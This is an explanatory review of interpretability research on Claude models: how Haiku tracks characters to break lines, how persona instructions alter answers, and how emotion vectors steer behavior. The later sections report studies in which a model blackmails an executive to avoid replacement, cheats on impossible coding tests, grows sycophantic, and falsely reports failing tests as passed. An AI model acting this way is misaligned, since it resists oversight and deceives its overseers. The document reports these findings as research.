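They describe rippled curves as optimal, meaning they keep counts as distinct as possible in a few dimensions. They showed this in simplified models that ignore the widening of the hills, so the result explains the general shape but doesn't prove that Haiku's exact curve is the best one. Ripples alone are also not enough for a boundary head, which has to move every count along to the next. No single linear operation can do this on the simulated curve. A combination of rotations does allow it, and explains at most 10 percent less of the variance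 in Haiku's curve than the best possible fit with the same number of dimensions.

### Does the next word fit?

The most influential feature in the aluminum graph appears late in the model. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a feature that the boundary heads activate. In effect, Haiku has a candidate for the next word before it computes whether the word fits.

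Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token vary along almost perpendicular directions, so adding them together loses neither. On a graph with the characters remaining on one axis and the length of the next word on the other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. In the example, 8 characters remain and the word needs 10, so the point falls on the "break" side.

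On real text, a plane in three dimensions separated places where a newline comes next from places where it does not, with an AUC of 0.91. Given one place of each kind, the plane ranks them correctly 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors arise because Haiku has predicted the wrong next word. The plane also doesn't fully explain line breaking, since many words consist of several tokens and the researchers did not work out how Haiku handles those. They also didn't establish how it determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length. It could use the longest line so far or an average of recent ones.

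### Testing the mechanism

The researchers could check whether Haiku uses the count that decoders find, which wasn't possible with the COSMOS recordings. When they deleted the count subspace in one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where a newline came next but hardly changed elsewhere.

They also replaced the count at the end of the aluminum example by subtracting the average activity for 42 characters and adding the average for some other number, and they adjusted the preceding token to match. Changing only the six directions of the count subspace in three early layers changed whether Haiku broke the line. The same kind of substitution worked for the number of characters remaining.

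One test used a "visual illusion". The researchers found that the counting heads also attend to the marker "@@" in git diffs, which list changes to code. This makes sense because the relevant text may start after the marker instead of at the newline. The researchers then put "@@" into the aluminum example, where it means nothing. The heads attended to it, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline reliably. Adding "@@" could also mislead the model when it was asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

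To test whether any odd pair of characters would do this, they inserted 180 pairs in the same positions. Without an insertion, the probability of a newline was 0.79. Most pairs reduced it moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and nearly all of those were code symbols or delimiters, such as "}}" and "||". The pairs that diverted the heads' attention most also tended to affect the newline's probability most.

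The "@@" result is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers predicted an odd failure from what they knew about particular heads. The other pairs are weaker evidence. A code symbol might also make Haiku treat the text as code, which follows different rules for line breaks, and a correlation can't separate that effect from distraction.

Other models seem to have a similar curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested models whose weights anyone can download, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. It found smooth, ordered curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, but only a weak version in GPT-2. Size didn't explain the difference, since GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 percent of the newlines correctly while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 percent. The training text probably matters more.

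These models differed from Haiku. The position was easiest to read somewhat later in the models, never in the first two layers, and three directions captured about 94 to 98 percent of the variance in the stronger models. Using a single line width may explain part of this. The replication covers only the representation, because the researchers did not test whether the models use the curve or have boundary heads.

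### Features or geometry?

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without features, by training decoders and swapping activity between prompts, but made almost no progress. They didn't know that Haiku represents the count and the line width separately, and they didn't expect it to store the width only at newlines. They also started with linear decoders, which fit a quantity along a straight line. Such a decoder is misleading here because it accounts for 98.5 percent of the variation in the count even though the representation is curved.

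The researchers used features to work out what to look for. QK attributions paired a feature for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" with one for a current character count of 35 to 50, which led them to the curves and the boundary heads. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines until the team measured them on text wrapped at known widths.

In their view, the ten features and the curve describe the same object, apart from small errors in the reconstruction, but the curve is a much simpler description. It shows a boundary head as a rotation, rather than a long list of interactions between particular counts and particular widths. They call the needless complexity of stopping at features a "complexity tax". Removing it took a lot of work by hand, and was possible because a character count, unlike most concepts in a language model, is easy to measure.

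The interpretability company Goodfire puts more weight on geometry. *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The features that make up the curve have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "The word 'correlation'". None of the labels mentions rhyme, so a person reading them one at a time would miss the rhyming pattern. The shape can matter for steering too. In a small model trained on images of a car in a valley, moving the activity along a curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, while moving it in a straight line produced garbled images and made the car jump.

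Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. They found each manifold's geometry spread over many partly redundant features, each covering a small region, whereas ideally a small fixed group of features would span it. The results were tidier in Haiku, where dictionaries of different sizes all produced much the same set of count features. Haiku's line-breaking may be an unusually clean case, as Gurnee and colleagues suspected, because models get so much training on the task.

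Their paper called for methods that find manifolds automatically, and some now exist. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had already found circles for the days of the week and the months by clustering sparse autoencoder features. Bhalla and colleagues group features that switch on together, or exclude each other, more often than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered known manifolds for temperature, color and political bias, and revealed a new one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But they call such after-the-fact grouping unreliable, because many features respond to several things at once. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a method that looks for manifolds directly by learning features in blocks, so far only in vision models.

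Finding a curve also doesn't establish that a model uses its curvature. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how the open model Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger of two numbers. Its representations of numbers are curved, but swapping values along a single straight direction for each number was enough to change the answer. The model adds the representations of the two numbers along nearly perpendicular directions, and MLP neurons then compare them.

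This doesn't contradict the argument about boundary heads, which concerns comparisons made inside an attention score. Qwen's method is closer to Haiku's last step, where the space remaining and the length of the word also lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Qwen's task was also easier because the two numbers always differed by at least ten, so the model never had to tell 41 from 42. Still, the Qwen result is a useful warning that researchers have to test each computation separately, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks.

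On the evidence so far, geometry gives the better explanation once someone has found the right curve, but features are still the more practical way to find it. Both automatic methods for language models described above start from sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* says sparse autoencoders remain useful, but calls finding manifolds automatically "only half the battle", since researchers also need to know what the model does with them.

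### Place cells and boundary cells

Mice and other mammals have place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place, and boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's count features to place cells on a straight track, and they compare the features that the boundary heads activate to boundary cells. In both cases, a group of units with overlapping ranges covers a continuous quantity. The ranges also widen at higher counts, which resembles how brains represent larger numbers less precisely.

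The researchers call these parallels suggestive and the analogies imperfect. They also say they are not claiming a direct analogy between the "@@" effect and human visual illusions, although both may come from applying a learned expectation in the wrong setting.

The resemblance to single cells may also come partly from the method. Neuroscientists record a place cell directly, whereas Haiku's count features come from a dictionary trained to keep few features active at once. Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders split other smooth curves, such as the one for years, into features with similar overlapping peaks of activity. The widening is harder to attribute to the method, because it also appeared in decoders that the researchers trained separately for each count, without features. The paper contains no evidence on whether brains detect a boundary by rotating one representation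 against another, as Haiku does.

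## How do representations of emotions and personas change what Claude does?

When Claude replies to a user, it writes as a character called the Assistant, which Anthropic shapes in a later stage of training. In a short note he wrote alone for Anthropic's August 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Kauvar studied what happens when an instruction replaces that character with another.

Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and should answer directly, then asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied, "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups." Without that instruction, or when told to be a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

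The attribution graph suggested that features for "preschool student" activated features for preschool-age children, although the prompt mentioned neither a child nor an age. These in turn seemed to activate features for role-playing as a child, which made "I don't know" a more likely answer. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also contributed. It was active for the graduate student too, so it could not make Haiku refuse by itself. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which Haiku answered as the preschooler, and turning it up on that question made a refusal more likely. Steering with one of the child features was enough to make Haiku answer "How old are you?" with "I'm 5 years old!" instead of saying that it is an AI.

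Kauvar offered the note as an example of the perspective that studying a single graph can give on a problem, and called the circuit "proposed". That caution seems right, because the steering shows that the child features matter, but one graph can't show whether other personas work the same way.

When Haiku played a small child, it also took on the child's ignorance. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked whether the Assistant takes on human emotional patterns in a similar way. Representing emotions should help a model predict human writing, since a desperate character acts differently from a calm one, and the model might use the same representations when it writes the Assistant's lines. Kauvar, one of five core contributors among the paper's sixteen authors, led the tracking of emotion representations through transcripts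 of realistic tasks. Jack Lindsey ran the steering experiments on the same tasks.

### Making an emotion vector

The team listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. A character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not contain the word or a direct synonym. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion e, they averaged the results over all its stories to get m_e, then subtracted m̄, the average across all the emotions:

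v_e = m_e − m̄

Some of what remained had nothing to do with emotion. To remove it, the team recorded the model's activity on neutral dialogues and found the principal components that explained half of its variance. They then subtracted from each vector its projection onto those components. Projecting the residual stream onto the resulting emotion vector measures how active the emotion concept is at a given token.

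These vectors start from a list that people chose, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels. Sofroniew and colleagues note that the same method could extract vectors for many other concepts, including some, like hunger, that hardly apply to a language model. So having 171 vectors doesn't mean much without knowing when they are active and what they do.

In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varied between prompts. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, just before the Assistant's reply the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

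### The shape of the emotion space

Similar emotions have similar vectors. The first principal component of these vectors explains 26 percent of their variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along this component correlate with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at r = 0.81. The second component explains 15 percent of the variance and correlates with arousal, or intensity, at r = 0.66. Many psychological accounts of emotion treat valence and arousal as the two main dimensions.

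Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this particularly surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, would show similar structure, and they treat the result as a sanity check.

A close replication supports the findings on the geometry of Claude's emotion representations. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories by Sonnet 4.5. Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72. The correlation was already 0.48 in the fixed numbers the model assigns to each token before the first layer. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, about the same as in Claude, but only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

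Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found valence correlations that peaked across layers at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, two smaller open models. In Gemma, the correlation fell sharply soon after its peak. The arousal correlation reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but no more than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, whichever model read them. The method may need a fairly capable model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared nine small models and reports that the method did not yield spaces organized by valence, although steering with emotion vectors still changed the models' behavior.

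The valence axis therefore looks like a general property of language models above a certain size, while the evidence for arousal is mixed.

### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

The researchers first measured Sonnet 4.5's preferences to find out whether the vectors affect behavior. They offered it pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

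The team then steered with one vector at a time while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises the chance that the model picks an activity over an equally rated one from 50 to about 77 percent. Across 35 vectors, those that correlated most strongly with preference also shifted it most (r = 0.85). The steering was strong, at half the typical size of the residual stream.

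The blackmail experiments used a fifth of that strength or less. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. Steering toward "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 percent, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66 percent. Steering toward "calm" or away from "desperate" reduced it to zero. These results come from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognizes such tests so readily that it never blackmails anyone in them.

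The effects of the other emotions did not depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. Suppressing "nervous" increased it, apparently by removing the model's hesitation. "Angry" increased it up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model was so furious in tone that it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Strongly suppressing "calm" often had the same result. The graders did not count these cases as blackmail, so a falling blackmail rate doesn't always mean better behavior.

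The team also used seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. In one, the model must sum a list of numbers faster than Python can. The test lists all rise in equal steps, so a shortcut formula passes the tests but gives wrong answers for other lists. Kauvar tracked the "desperate" vector and found that it became more active as attempts failed and less active once the shortcut passed. Across the seven tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time with "desperate" suppressed at a strength of 0.1 and about 70 percent of the time with it added at the same strength. "Calm" had the opposite effect, lowering the rate from about 65 percent to 10.

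When researchers added the "desperate" representation, the model's written reasoning on the summing task stayed composed while it cheated, whereas suppressing "calm" produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." A monitor that reads only the text could miss the influence of "desperate".

Adding "calm" also carries risks. In tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. When one user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested that this was coincidence. With "loving" added, it advised the user to stop "fearing your gift".

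### Does Claude stay in an emotional state?

The vectors seem to track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is currently reading or writing. In prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's, activity at the colon just before the reply correlated strongly with the reply's emotional content (r = 0.87) but only weakly with activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.11). The same vectors also represent the emotions of characters other than the Assistant. In the blackmail scenario, "desperate" was active while the model read the executive's pleas to keep the affair quiet, and again while Alex weighed its own options.

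The researchers also looked for a more lasting representation of emotion. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

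Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state, although they could not rule one out. They point out that a language model may not need one. Brains maintain a state through continuing activity, whereas attention heads can look up earlier text whenever it becomes relevant. A model could therefore produce a reply that sounds consistently sad by activating the same concept again at each token.

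The paper does not explicitly compare its findings with the eye-puff experiments by Kauvar and colleagues. In those experiments, the response in mice outlasted the puffs by tens of seconds. By that standard, the emotion vectors look more like the fast initial signal than the state that follows it. However, the neutral-tone control showed that persistence alone doesn't make a state emotional, and a model might get the same effect on behavior by rereading its whole context instead of maintaining a persistent state.

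### Emotions, words or situations?

The ban on naming the emotion in the stories makes it less likely that the vectors simply detect emotional words, and so does the Tylenol test. Late layers also handle negation, so "not feeling" an emotion barely activates its vector there. In Gemma, Hollowell found that even when a document contained the emotion word, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. This also counts against word detection, but at least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own, so the peaks are a poor guide to what a vector means.

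Steering could still change behavior by changing which words a model is likely to use. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes a study of Llama and Qwen models that explains changes in refusals this way. Words used to refuse tend to be negative and low in arousal, so steering along the valence and arousal axes makes them more or less likely. This explanation seems harder to apply to a model that cheats on a coding task in calm, technical prose.

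Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises the more serious objection that the vectors may track situations, such as having few options left, which people happen to describe in emotional language. Steering with "desperate" would then work only because desperation overlaps with the situation that drives the behavior. Peiris cites Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them, as did a vector for the personality trait "perfectionist". Peiris also finds it odd that satisfaction rose as Mythos presented an incorrect proof, but this point is weak, since people are also pleased with proofs they wrongly believe.

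If Peiris is right, a monitor for desperation could miss a model that is calmly hiding something. Peiris proposes checking whether emotion vectors are active in cases of concealment that Anthropic analyzed with sparse autoencoder features. Sofroniew and colleagues had already conceded that details of the stories probably still affect their vectors, and that many other representations contribute to blackmail and cheating.

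*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. On an impossible coding task, the open model Qwen3.6-27B cheated 97 percent of the time. Subtracting a desperation vector cut this to 64 percent, and subtracting a "task badness" vector, made from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, cut it to 39 percent. The researchers then split the task badness vector into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for and a remainder. At equal strength, subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33 percent, while subtracting the remainder reduced it to 70 percent.

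This suggests that emotion and situation both matter, but emotion matters more. It doesn't fully answer Peiris, because emotion vectors made from stories may already contain information about situations. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also compared the task badness direction with a "value axis" based on a June 2026 paper by Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, which found that models encode whether they are on track toward a goal. The two directions were almost unrelated, perhaps because the teams built them differently.

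Two of their other findings are reasons for caution about using steering as evidence or as a remedy. The effective doses were about ten times as large as the natural rise in task badness before a hack, so that rise probably explains only part of the cheating. At double the dose that produced a 39 percent cheating rate, the model stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

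### What are "functional emotions"?

Sofroniew and colleagues use this term for emotional patterns of expression and behavior that come from representations of emotion concepts. They do not address whether a language model can have subjective experience, and they ask readers to treat the results as evidence that Claude has representations of emotion concepts that affect its behavior. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, defends the vocabulary on practical grounds, arguing that "desperate" describes a measurable pattern with measurable effects and that avoiding such words could mean missing important behavior.

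In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts but doesn't have functional emotions. They base this on what emotions do, rather than on the absence of a body or of feelings. In their view, an emotion does more than influence output. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and these effects last for a while. They argue that Claude's processing has a fixed structure that emotion vectors don't reorganize. They also doubt that one consistent vector per emotion resembles anything in the brain, where the same emotion produces varying patterns of activity.

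The point about persistence is strong, and Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree with it. The point about attention is weaker because, although Claude's architecture is fixed, what its attention heads attend to depends on which features are active. In one multiple-choice question, for example, refusal features drew attention away from the correct answer. The emotion paper doesn't test whether "afraid" or "desperate" has a similar effect.

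Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emotion" and doesn't affect the steering results. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, compares Anthropic's usage to saying that a laptop has memory, which nobody takes to mean that it remembers its past. She would still prefer another term but thinks good alternatives are hard to find.

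### Which features will steer behavior?

An investigator might find several features that all seem to concern desperation, some of which may have no effect on behavior. The usual descriptions of a feature, which list the texts that activate it most and the tokens it directly makes more likely, can't be used to tell which ones affect behavior. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner suggested looking at which later features a feature connects to.

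The first example is two features for "green" that look alike. Both are active when the model is asked for the color of grass and answers "green". Suppressing the first changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the second leaves it unchanged. The second feature feeds later features for color codes in software. When the model is asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

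The researchers rank the connections by taking the fixed weight between two features and adjusting it for how the two are active together on real text. Without this adjustment, the list could include strong connections that are rarely used.

For a broader test, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's response to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The score is

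(predicted rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions were barely better than guessing, and adding the later features helped only modestly. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked between second and third on average.

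The researchers also applied the method to a blackmail scenario, which Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes as a test and refuses to go along with. Of several desperation features, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features about discussing it. Steering with that one feature made the model blackmail, but steering with the others had no effect.

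Goel, Kauvar and Turner say the problem is far from solved. Ten groups is a small sample, and each contained exactly one feature that the researchers already knew would work. Someone investigating a real incident would not know whether any of the candidates would work.
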